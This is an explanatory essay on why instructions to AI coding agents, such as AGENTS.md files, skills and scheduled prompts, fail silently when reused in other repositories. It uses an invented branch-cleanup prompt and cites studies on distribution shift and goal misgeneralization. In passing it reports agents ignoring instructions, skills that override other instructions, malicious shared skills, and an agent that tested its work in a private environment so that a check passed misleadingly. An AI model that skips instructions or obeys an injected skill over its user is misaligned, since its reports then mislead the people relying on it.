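# How one instruction to an AI agent fails silently in settings it was not written for

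## What an instruction takes for granted about its setting

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command shell, a database or a mail program. The model only produces text. A program called the harness supplies the model's context, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and decides when the run stops. Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw are harnesses, and the same model can work in any of them.

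People who use agents every day write standing instructions that apply to many later runs, so they don't have to repeat themselves. These often take the form of an instruction file, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its official site. The file is ordinary text with no required fields. It typically contains a project's conventions and the commands for installing, building and testing it, and agents try to run the test commands they find there. A large project can have many such files, and the one nearest the code being edited takes precedence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file named CLAUDE.md in the same way, and its documentation describes the contents as context rather than enforced configuration. This means that a model interprets the text, rather than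 a program executing it line by line.

A skill is a packaged procedure. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which can also hold scripts and reference documents. The file's header gives the skill's name and a short description of when to use it, and the body gives the steps. The agent sees only the header at first, about 100 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). It loads the body when it judges the skill relevant, and the other files when it needs them. So the agent picks a skill before it has read any conditions that the author put in the body.

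Then there is the scheduled prompt, which a harness sends to an agent at fixed times, often with nobody watching.

All of these texts are easy to copy. An IT department can place one CLAUDE.md on every machine in a company, and Claude Code reserves a special location for it. Strangers share skills through public marketplaces. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 124,425 records from two of them on 20 August 2026. Zhang and colleagues gathered 138,133 distinct skill files from 20,556 public repositories. They noted that sharing skills assumes a published skill should still work outside the task, repository or conversation that produced it. Many of the files looked to them like notes written for a narrow local purpose and shared later.

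Whether the premise holds depends on the setting, which is everything outside the instruction that determines its effect: files, data, tools, people, permissions, model, harness and date. The home setting is the one the instruction's author had in mind.

### One instruction in 40 repositories

Suppose a developer writes a scheduled prompt for one code repository, and it works so well that the company installs it in 40:

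> Every Friday delete the branches already merged into main, run pytest tests/, and report.

The example is invented, but the behavior of the tools in it is documented. Git, the program that keeps the history of most software projects, stores that history as commits, each of which points back to the commit or commits before it. A branch is a name for the newest commit in a line of work, called its tip. Developers do a piece of work on a short-lived branch and then merge it into the trunk, the line that everyone shares, here called main. After that, the branch is no longer needed. To find such branches, an agent would most likely run `git branch --merged main`. This lists the branches whose tips can be reached by starting at main's newest commit and following the pointers backwards (Git, 2025). The command therefore tests a property of the history, while the developer meant roughly "branches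 we have finished with".

In the setting the instruction was written for, the finished branches are the ones reachable from the trunk. The team merges with the default button on GitHub, the hosting service. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that this button adds every commit of the branch to the trunk, together with a commit that marks the merge. Git therefore lists all the finished branches, the agent deletes them, the tests pass, and the Friday report is correct.

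In another repository, the trunk has the older name master and there is no main, so Git stops with an error. It did not always handle bad arguments this well. Reutner-Fischer (2012), in *[BUG] git branch --merged $unknown_checksum segfaults*, found that the command crashed when given the identifier of a commit that did not exist, and a developer patched it to exit with a message instead. Both are loud failures, which stop the run or show as an error. The agent can look around, find master and carry on, or a person can read the message and fix the prompt. But if the agent leaves out the word main, Git compares against whichever branch the working copy is currently on and returns a plausible list for the wrong branch.

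Some teams squash branches when merging them, which GitHub describes as combining all of a branch's commits into a single new commit on the trunk. The new commit holds the same changes but has no pointer to the branch, so the branch's tip never becomes reachable from the trunk and git does not count the branch as merged. In *git gone*, Haack (2025) describes a set of shorthand commands for cleaning up branches that had worked for years but stopped working at a new employer, where nearly all repositories squash. In such a repository, the agent finds no merged branches, deletes nothing, and reports that the repository is clean. The report is correct by git's definition, but the developer takes it to mean that no branches with finished work are left, which is false. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong or missing result that produces no error, question or warning in the agent's report.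 Ordinary scripts can fail in the same way. The clean-up script in *how to delete all squash merged local git branches with one terminal command* prints "Done!" at the end whether or not it found anything to delete.

GitHub's third method, rebasing, causes the same omission because it gives every commit a new identifier when adding it to the trunk. The omission can also be partial. Gitsweeper's *Branch Detection Improvement Advice*, the notes from one clean-up session, records 80 local branches, of which 49 were safe to delete. Matching commits against the trunk's history would have found 37 of them. The other 12 had been squash-merged, and finding them took a query to GitHub. An agent with the Friday prompt would have deleted 37 branches and reported 37, which looks like a good result, whereas an empty list every week might eventually make somebody suspicious.

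The worst of the four outcomes requires a long-lived branch. Say the company still supports version 2 of its product on a branch named release/2.x, and merges each fix made there back into main. From that merge until the next fix, the tip of release/2.x is reachable from main, so git lists it with the leftover branches. The ordinary delete option would not stop the agent from deleting it, because git checks only that the branch is fully merged into its counterpart on the server, or into the current branch if it has no counterpart. The manual's notes recommend `--merged` for finding branches that "can be safely deleted". Deletion is safe in the sense that git loses no commits, because main contains them all, but it removes the branch where the next fix for version 2 belongs and where release scripts look for it. If the agent deletes the branch on the server as well as in its own copy, everybody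 loses it. The report reads "deleted 6 merged branches", and even if it lists the six names, nothing marks release/2.x as different. A branch that a colleague opened on Thursday and has not yet committed to would also be deleted, since its tip is a commit of main.

People who write git recipes for others know about this problem. The 2020 guide *clean up your git branches and repositories* points out that the list of merged branches includes the trunk, filters it out, and tells readers to add any other long-lived branch to the filter by hand. A person who copies the recipe also reads that instruction. The Friday prompt doesn't include one because the repository it was written for had no other long-lived branch.

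The second half of the prompt can fail visibly or silently. If the tests directory is missing or empty, `pytest` (a program that runs tests written in Python) returns a nonzero exit code. pytest's *Exit codes* lists 4 for a usage error and 5 for a run that found no tests. Code 0 means only that the tests pytest collected have passed. If a repository keeps a few old tests in tests/ and the important ones next to each component, the agent gets a 0 and reports that all tests pass, even though the important ones did not run.

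Fixing one assumption can introduce others. Haack's new command finds local branches whose server copy is gone and assumes that GitHub or a colleague deleted that copy after a merge. Git still does not count these branches as merged, so the command has to force the deletion, which Haack admits is "a bit scary". If a team also deletes abandoned branches from the server, the command would force-delete local branches that nobody ever merged. The command also needs a local record of which branch is the default, and it fails with a visible error in fresh copies of a repository that lack one.

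### What the assumptions concern

Linguists would call most of these assumptions presuppositions, which are claims that must be true for the instruction to make sense. Sorting them by subject makes them easier to find in advance.

| What the assumption concerns | In the Friday prompt | A setting where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Names and places | The trunk is main, and the tests are in tests/ | The trunk is master, or tests sit beside each component |
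| Data and units | The history records every merge; "Friday" is the same day for scheduler and team | The team squashes; the scheduler runs on London time and the team works in Auckland |
| People and authority | Whoever installed the prompt may delete any merged branch, and somebody reads the report | A release manager decides about release branches; the report goes to a channel nobody opens |
| Tools | Git and pytest are present and give the results they give at home | The project is in JavaScript, or its tests need a special start-up command |
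| Model and harness | The model receives the whole text and spares important branches without being told | The harness reads a different file, or the model takes git's list literally |

When an instruction uses a name that doesn't exist in its setting, the tool raises an error because it has nothing to work on. The failure can be silent when the name exists but refers to the wrong thing. For example, a repository whose trunk is master may still contain an abandoned branch named main, left over from an unfinished renaming. In that repository, `git branch --merged main` runs without an error but checks which branches were merged into the abandoned branch instead of the trunk. False assumptions about data are often silent for the same reason, since the command is well formed and the objects exist, but their meaning has changed.

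Authority is even harder to check from inside a run. A server can verify that the agent's account has permission to delete release/2.x, but that permission doesn't show whether the release manager agreed to the deletion.

When an instruction about tools fails, the cause is often a program that is present but not quite the right one. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, describes Kubo, a Go-language project whose instruction file tells agents to build with `make build` instead of the usual `go build`, because the project's build script supplies settings that the program needs. A company-wide instruction to build every Go project with `go build` would be reasonable for most projects but wrong for Kubo. Zhang and colleagues list cruder examples from public skills, including paths that exist on only one kind of machine and commands such as `pbcopy`, which copies text to the clipboard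 on a Mac.

They also found skills with the name of a particular model written into them. Assumptions about the model and harness can be less visible. AGENTS.md gives the configuration lines that make two other coding agents, Aider and Gemini CLI, read the file. If a developer forgets the line, the agent may work without the instructions, and its output might not show this. Kearns warns that agents also differ in how they find and combine several instruction files in one repository, and advises teams to test this for the agents they rely on.

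### Differences of place, time and machinery

Haack's commands failed because they were used in a new place, but they would also have failed at the old employer if it had switched to squash merging. Kearns's advice on upkeep covers such changes. When a project moves from one package manager to another, the commands in its instruction file must change too, and when a directory of generated code moves, an old warning about the previous path "is worse than no warning". An instruction that was correct when written but is now wrong is called a stale instruction.

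The model and harness that carry out an instruction can change while the files and the date stay the same. Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks on all nine combinations of three models and three harnesses, and compared the pass rate with and without the skills supplied for each task. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Based on the logs, one reason seems to be that a recommended procedure became a burden when the agent struggled to carry it out or adapt it. Some of the reversals may be chance variation between runs, and an automatic checker caught the failures, so the result is not evidence about whether such failures go unnoticed. It does suggest that whether a skill works depends partly on the model and harness.

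Much of the experimental evidence on agents and false instructions comes from cases where an instruction stays fixed while a single repository changes. That evidence is also relevant to instructions moved between settings. In both cases, the instruction relies on a fact that holds in one setting but not another, and the agent sees only the instruction and the setting where the fact is false. However, a repository that has changed usually keeps traces of its former state in its history, and the people who changed it may remember what they did. A prompt from another company comes with no such history or people to consult, so experiments on change over time probably make the problem look easier than it is when an instruction moves between settings.

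### Disobedience, attacks and plain mistakes

Similar damage can have other causes. Agents sometimes skip instructions, as Cheng and colleagues note, and an agent that ignored the first half of the Friday prompt would leave the same stale branches behind as one that followed it in a squashing repository. Their reports might be identical, in which case the two could be told apart only by the log of tool calls. The difference matters because firmer wording may help with a disobedient agent, while "ALWAYS delete EVERY merged branch" makes the loss of release/2.x more likely.

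Deliberate attacks are a real problem for shared skills. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108. In their own collection, though, the main problem was ordinary, unintentional packaging defects.

An instruction can also be wrong in the repository it was written for. If the developer had typed "mian" for "main", the mistake would have shown up on the first Friday. The release-branch case is arguably partly this kind of mistake, because the home team could open a release branch next spring and the prompt would delete it. A careful author, on this view, would have written "except release branches" from the start. But that exception is obvious only to someone who already has such a branch in mind, and the other 39 repositories may contain branches that feed a demonstration site, that an auditor has asked the company to keep, or that a customer's build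 system reads every night. The author could not have learned about these from the home repository.

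## Why success in one setting does not carry over to the next

Suppose the Friday prompt has run in its home repository for three months without a mistake. That is good evidence that it will work there next Friday, but much weaker evidence that it will work in the other 39 repositories. Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases people used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in practice.

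### Two kinds of shift

The usual analysis describes each case by its observable features, X, and the right answer for it, Y. In the clean-up half of the Friday prompt, each case is a branch, X is what git shows about it, and Y is whether the team would want it deleted. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the standard definitions of two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the right answer for a given X stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer for a given X changes.

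Release branches are an example of covariate shift, if X includes a branch's name and age. The home team would have kept release/2.x too, but it never had such a branch. Squash merging causes concept shift, because a branch whose tip is not in main is unfinished work in the home repository but may well be finished in a repository that squashes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a database example in which an agent asked to show "churned users" counted everybody who had not logged in for 30 days, although the organization had its own definition of churn. The same customer record can count as churned at one company and active at another.

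Whether this is concept shift or covariate shift depends partly on what the agent looks at. If X includes the repository's merge method, squashed branches are a kind of branch that the home repository never had, and the shift is covariate shift. An agent that reads only git's list can't tell the two situations apart, but it could if it also read the merge settings.

Measuring concept shift means comparing the right answer at home with the right answer elsewhere for the same X. If that X never occurred at home, there is no home answer to compare, and Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure can then take any value. Their replacement matches each new case with similar home cases and compares the answers across the pairs. This makes the shift measurable if cases with known answers are available from both settings. It would also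 pair release/2.x with whichever home branch it most resembles, possibly a merged feature branch that everybody wanted deleted. The agent makes the same comparison when it treats release/2.x as another leftover branch.

### What a test at home can show

The developer probably tried a few wordings of the prompt and kept the one that deleted the right branches. All of the prompt's assumptions were true in the setting where the developer tested it, so its success there can't show which of them the result depends on.

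With eight assumptions, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 sets of assumptions that the result might depend on, and a successful test in the original setting is compatible with all of them. To narrow them down, the developer needs to test in settings where an assumption is false. Eight such tests, one for each assumption, would be enough if the assumptions don't interact. But the developer would first have to list the assumptions, and the ones that cause trouble are those nobody thought of.

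Rerunning a prompt in the setting it was written for often doesn't reveal a gap in the instruction, because the model can fill the gap the same way each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short Python tasks whose descriptions left something important open. The programs varied more than they did for complete descriptions, but for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, ten attempts produced ten programs with indistinguishable behavior. A developer who compared those programs would have seen no sign that the description was incomplete.

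Machine learning researchers knew of the same problem before they worried about prompts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data from the home setting that wasn't used in training. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On ordinary test images, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

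A simple example is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. The pair β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does the pair β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. Even careful analysis of the early data can't settle which pair is right, because their predictions diverge only later.

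D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the rule that best fits the training data necessarily does badly elsewhere. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which improved its predictions on the training data. The Friday prompt is mostly a case of underspecification. "Delete the branches already merged into main" and "delete the branches we have finished with, except any that people still use" would give the same results in the original setting, so the developer had no reason to prefer the longer wording, even though it would do better elsewhere.

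### What prompts leave out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a prompt omits a requirement its author cares about. They collected 60 plausible requirements for the three jobs of explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a job, and checked the output against all of them. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

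These lucky guesses help explain why incomplete prompts pass their tests. They were most common for formatting, at 70.7%, and much rarer for conditional requirements, at 22.9%. A conditional requirement applies only in some cases, such as a reminder about visas for trips abroad. "Spare the release branches" is also conditional. A test in the original setting is least likely to cover this kind of requirement, and a model is least likely to guess it.

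The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also less stable. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of the same model family, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. So a prompt can depend on model behavior that the prompt's author never noticed.

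Stating everything can also make models more likely to miss individual requirements. Models met single requirements 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in one prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Those models date from 2024, and current ones probably handle long lists better. The study also evaluated written answers, where an omission is easier to fix than a branch deleted by an agent.

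*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified if the request and the available context together don't settle what the agent should do. By that definition, the same words can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. The Friday prompt left nothing important open in its original setting because the repository supplied the missing details, but copying the prompt to another setting doesn't bring that context with it.

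*ACCORD* (2026) points out that the new setting may contain the missing facts, but agents often fall back on habits from training instead of looking for them. Models also don't reliably ask. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) took factual questions and removed the words that identified what they were about. The models asked for clarification on only 33.7% of these questions, and the share of questions that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Among the answers they gave, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

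Agents that write their own instructions can also leave out the limits of their setting. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that saved lessons for later tasks. Many of the lessons recommended using an API, an interface that lets software use a service directly, but the agent could only browse. The component that wrote the lessons had no information about that limit.

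### The comparison with goal misgeneralization

A similar failure can occur in AI systems that learn by trial and error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. The agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but in every training level, going right had earned the same reward. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new setting but its goal doesn't.

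In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model with ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but the examples fit equally well with a rule of always asking a question first.

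The comparison explains why tests in the original setting miss the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every ideal way of pursuing the substitute goal is also ideal for the intended one. Training on such levels never penalizes the substitute. The paper also proves that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the substitute goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels distinguish the goals, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still pass, because its mistakes lower the average score by at most α. Likewise, anyone who accepts a 97.5% success rate across the 40 repositories will accept a prompt that wrecks one of them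 every time.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better but still imperfect results by concentrating training on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. Someone testing the Friday prompt could likewise look for the repository where it would do the most damage. They would learn more from it than from ten more repositories like the first.

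The worst failures look competent. Shah and colleagues separate failures of goal from failures of capability, in which a system gets stuck or acts at random. An agent that stops because `main` doesn't exist has a capability problem, at least for the moment, and usually does little harm. An agent that deletes `release/2.x` has a goal problem, because it carries out every step correctly but removes a branch it should have kept.

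The mistake in CoinRun is in a different place from the mistake in the Friday prompt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from misspecification, in which the stated objective fails to capture what people want. In CoinRun, the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. The Friday prompt's failure is closer to misspecification, because the written objective itself stops matching what people want. The two can occur together, for example if the model has also learned a different meaning of "merged" from the one intended.

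Two other differences make the written case easier to deal with. Anyone can read the prompt and question the word "merged", whereas Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out whether their agent was moving right or moving toward the wall. A language model also has a great deal of information that the prompt doesn't mention. The CoinRun agent could not have learned that people care about coins more than walls, but a model given the branch name release/2.x has a fair chance of inferring that somebody needs the branch, though it may not act on that inference.

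### Which differences between settings matter

No two repositories are identical, and most differences are harmless. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out formally when a result from one population carries over to another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the Los Angeles results can be reweighted by New York's ages:

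P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means that the researchers administer treatment x themselves, y is the outcome, z is age, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 2% of older people. It then helps 7.6% of people in a city where 70% are younger, and 6% in a city where half are younger.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill matters only as a rough indicator of age. The original result applies unchanged if New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier and the ages in the two cities are the same, but not if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data could look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over depends on what causes the difference, and that statistics alone can't settle it. They draw a diagram of causes and mark every point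 where the two populations might differ. Leaving a point unmarked is a claim that the populations work the same way there. If every point is marked, nothing learned in one population can carry over to the other.

In the branch example, git's list corresponds to language skill because it is only an indicator of finished work. The list becomes unreliable when the merge method changes, but not when the programming language does. A Python team and a Rust team that both use GitHub's default merge button could therefore share the clean-up half of the prompt, but not the half that runs pytest.

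This question is more useful than asking how much the new setting resembles the old one. But answering it requires knowing how each setting works, and a person who installs a copied prompt often doesn't know. The formula also predicts average effects, so the predicted effect can be good even if one team loses its release branch.

### The arithmetic of 40 repositories

Small risks add up quickly when an instruction has several assumptions. Suppose the Friday prompt has eight independent assumptions, each true in 97% of repositories. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem pessimistic. The probability that all eight hold in a given repository is 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or 78%. In the other 22%, or about 9 of the 40 repositories, at least one is false. If each of those has a one-in-three chance of failing silently, about 3 will do so on average, and the chance of at least one silent failure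 is 95%.

The result is sensitive to the 97% figure. At 99%, about 3 repositories would violate an assumption, and at 95%, 13 or 14 would. A small pilot could miss the problem. If the company first tried the prompt in three randomly chosen repositories, there would be a 48% chance that all three satisfied every assumption.

Treating the assumptions as independent is unrealistic, though. A team that squashes its branches may also have its own test runner and release process, because the same people set them all up. If each assumption holds in 97% of repositories, the share with at least one violation could range from 3%, if the violations all fall in the same repositories, to 24%, if they never overlap. That is 1 to 10 of the 40 repositories.

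Suppose four of the repositories came with a company that the firm acquired. Each assumption holds with probability 80% in those four and 98.9% in the other 36, which keeps the overall average at 97%. About 6 repositories then violate at least one assumption, fewer than the 9 expected under independence. But more than half of them are among the four acquired ones, where the prompt will probably work in at most one. A pilot in three of the firm's own repositories would find no violation 76% of the time. Clustering therefore reduces the number of failures but makes a pilot in the firm's own repositories more misleading. It also helps, because one failure in an acquired repository is a good reason to check the other three.

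### A measured case

Few studies have measured how agents handle the same request in several settings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) instead varies the clarity of the instructions while holding the environment fixed, in 69 families of server-administration tasks. AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, comes closer. It simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with the data of about 100 fictitious users. According to *ProST* (2025), it contains 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, and 417 of the tasks form a harder "challenge" set with applications that don't appear in the training tasks. Each scenario has three variants of a similar request, with different users and different data in the applications.

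*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a plain agent that executes every action immediately, without the check the paper proposes to raise scores. With Qwen3.5-27B, the plain agent passed 58.4% of the challenge tasks but passed all three variants in only 43.2% of the scenarios. If the three results were independent, it would pass all three in about 20% of scenarios (0.584<sup>3</sup>). The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

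| Model and task set | Tasks passed | Scenarios with all three passed | Expected if independent | Chance that the other two pass, given one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, normal | 72.4% | 56.5% | 38% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, challenge | 58.4% | 43.2% | 20% | 74% |
| MiniMax M2.7, challenge | 53.0% | 35.3% | 15% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, challenge | 77.5% | 55.4% | 47% | 71% |

The gap between 58.4% and 43.2% shows how far a developer can trust one success. If a developer saw the agent pass one challenge variant and then relied on it for the other two, it would fail at least one of those 26% of the time. With GLM-5.3-Flash, which passes many more tasks, the figure is 29%. On these numbers, a better agent succeeds more often, but each success is no safer to generalize from.

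The gap between 43.2% and 20% shows that failures cluster. In the scenarios that the Qwen agent didn't fully complete, it passed an average of 0.8 out of three variants, so it must have failed every variant in many of them. Multiplying the single-task scores together for all three variants would badly underestimate how often the agent completes a whole scenario, just as the independent model overestimated how many of the 40 repositories would fail.

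Differences in difficulty between scenarios could explain the first gap, even if changing the setting had no effect. Suppose the agent passes any variant with probability 89% in 61% of the scenarios and 10% in the rest, regardless of the users and their data. It would then pass 58% of tasks and complete 43% of scenarios, which almost exactly matches the real scores. If it passed the first variant and failed the second, that would be chance, and it could just as easily have failed the first. Averages can't separate chance from the effect of the data, but running each variant many times would. If the agent failed one variant every time and passed the other variants of the same scenario, that variant would have to differ in some way that matters.

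The developer faces a similar risk whether the failures come from bad luck or a false assumption, since one success is weak evidence in both cases. The remedies differ, because repeating the home test would expose bad luck but not a false assumption. AppWorld also differs from the Friday prompt in ways that bias the comparison in opposite directions. Its variants are deliberately similar, so they probably differ less than 40 real repositories do. But its requests weren't each polished until they worked on one variant, as the Friday prompt was at home. AppWorld also has automatic tests that catch the failures, including the most common one in these runs, a required change that the agent never made. In a company's repositories, somebody would have to notice that the change was missing.

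## What breaks when the same skill is reused elsewhere

AppWorld tests how well an agent handles the same request in several settings. People write published skills for strangers to install, so these files show how well the instructions themselves work in new settings. Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on their 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. The checks fall into seven categories. In the table, the figure for body text counts only the most common defect, and the figure for safety combines rates that the paper gives separately for two groups of files.

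| Category | Typical defects | Files affected |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing about when to use the skill | 67.0% |
| Body text | A heading that repeats the skill's name, excessive length | At least 44.3% |
| Resources | Too much code or too many examples in the main file | 37.0% |
| Unwanted content | Installation notes, change logs, unfinished passages | 16.8% |
| Safety | Passwords, private file paths, unguarded deletions | About 10% |
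| Role and scope | Giving the agent a new persona, overriding other instructions | 6.8% |
| Portability | Fixed model names, paths or commands that exist on one system only | 5.8% |

Most of these are packaging faults. A heading that repeats the skill's name, for example, wastes a few tokens but breaks nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their result as "92% of skills are broken". They matched patterns in the text and did not run the skills on any task. Their only functional test checked whether a keyword search over 20,000 descriptions could find a given skill. With one kind of query, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description was clean and 82.6% if it was defective.

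Portability is the rarest category, with about 8,000 files. It appeared in 12.8% of files that carried an explicit marker of AI authorship and 4.6% of the others. Zhang and colleagues' untested hypothesis is that many skills began as conversations in which a developer solved one problem with an agent and then saved the result, including the paths and model names from that conversation.

The share of skills that depend on their original setting is probably well above 5.8%, because a pattern check finds only assumptions that are visible in the text. The Friday prompt would pass all four portability checks, since it names no model or operating system. Many of the defects that the checks do find would also produce a visible error, as a Mac command does on a Linux machine. Zhang and colleagues read 419 files that had passed the checks, all from popular repositories, and noticed that they consistently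 recorded the conventions of one project, framework or service. This local knowledge makes a skill worth loading in its original setting, but it is also the part most likely to be false elsewhere.

### Changing only the skill

An agent that fails while using a skill might have failed anyway. To test whether the skill was at fault, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares runs that differ only in the skill.

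Dong and colleagues took their tasks from early versions of two benchmarks, 84 from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and 490 from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both benchmarks supply a skill for each task and a program, called a verifier, that checks the finished work. They then searched two public skill-sharing sites for up to five more skills with similar names and descriptions. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness, attempted the tasks without a skill and with different skills. The task text, files, model, harness and verifier stayed the same, and the agent could ignore the skill it was given.

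With six skills, each task allows six comparisons with the no-skill run and 30 ordered comparisons between two skills, so the 574 tasks allowed up to 20,664 pairs. The researchers found 315 candidate cases among the pairs they ran. In each, the agent failed with one skill but passed without it or with another. They removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence, and cases in which the verifier was probably too narrow. They then read the logs of the rest and agreed on one cause for each, which left 125 confirmed failures.

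| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent filled in a required element wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The output was in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked in a different environment from the verifier's, or one in which a component failed | 13 |
| The procedure was too long to finish | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. In 38 cases the agent passed with no skill at all, so the skill apparently turned a success into a failure. In the other 87, the successful run used a different skill. The researchers kept the no-skill comparison whenever the same failure showed up in both comparisons, so the agent probably failed most of those 87 tasks without a skill too. In those cases the tested skill may have failed to help rather than caused harm. Two runs can also differ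 by chance, and the link between each failure and the skill rests on a reading of the logs.

In one of the 46 cases of a wrongly filled element, the task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent computed (exports − imports) / GDP but left out the multiplication by 100 that it included in the successful run, so every value was 100 times too small. With exports of 300, imports of 250 and a GDP of 1,000, it would enter 0.05 instead of 5. The formula is valid, the sign is right, and a chart of the results would have the right shape. The ratio would be correct in a workbook with percent-formatted cells, which store 5% as 0.05, but this workbook's cells did not have that format.

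A case from the environment group involves openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The task was to add a file to the library's own source repository, which held an old version that didn't work with the Python on the machine. In the successful run, the agent repaired the outdated line. In the failed run, it installed a modern openpyxl alside the old one, moved to another directory, and removed the repository from the places Python looks for packages, so it tested its work against the installed copy. The verifier imported the copy in the repository, and the work failed. The abandoned `main` branch in the first section causes the same kind of trouble, but here the agent had made the second copy itself, so its test covered only an environment that nobody else would use.

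Examples in a skill can also lead an agent to miss requirements of the task. Dong and colleagues describe a demonstration program that looks up passages in documents and passes them to a language model. The task required settings that let users configure both the retrieval and the model. The skill's example had settings only for retrieval, and so did the program the agent wrote.

Han and colleagues describe a case in which a skill led an agent to put files in the wrong folder. GitHub runs a repository's automatic jobs from files in `.github/workflows/`. The task was to add four such files to a repository of starter templates, which keeps them under `ci/` for other projects to copy. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in `ci/`, as the task said, and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, and the template's first line gave a location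 in `.github/workflows/`. With the skill loaded, the agent put the files under that folder, changed a reference between them to match, and failed 14 of the 16 checks. That location is right when GitHub is meant to run the jobs, but it was wrong for this repository, and the agent used it despite the task's explicit instruction.

Han and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. In 118 pairs of runs, adding a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In those pairs, the verifier reported missing or misplaced output in 39 of the runs with the skill and in none of the runs without it.

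A reused skill can also waste tokens and time even when the result is correct. Dong and colleagues confirmed 182 cases in which both runs passed but the skill increased both token use and running time, and at least one of them more than doubled. The most common cause, found in 67 cases, was repeated testing and checking after the work was done. A checklist that suits a risky change adds the same steps to every small one, and a user who sees only the finished work has little reason to suspect the extra effort.

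### Why the averages disagree

The two benchmarks have since grown, and their average gains differ widely. In the current version of SkillsBench, skills raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In SWE-Skills-Bench, which now tests 98 public skills on ten requirements each, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without skills to 76.9% with them.

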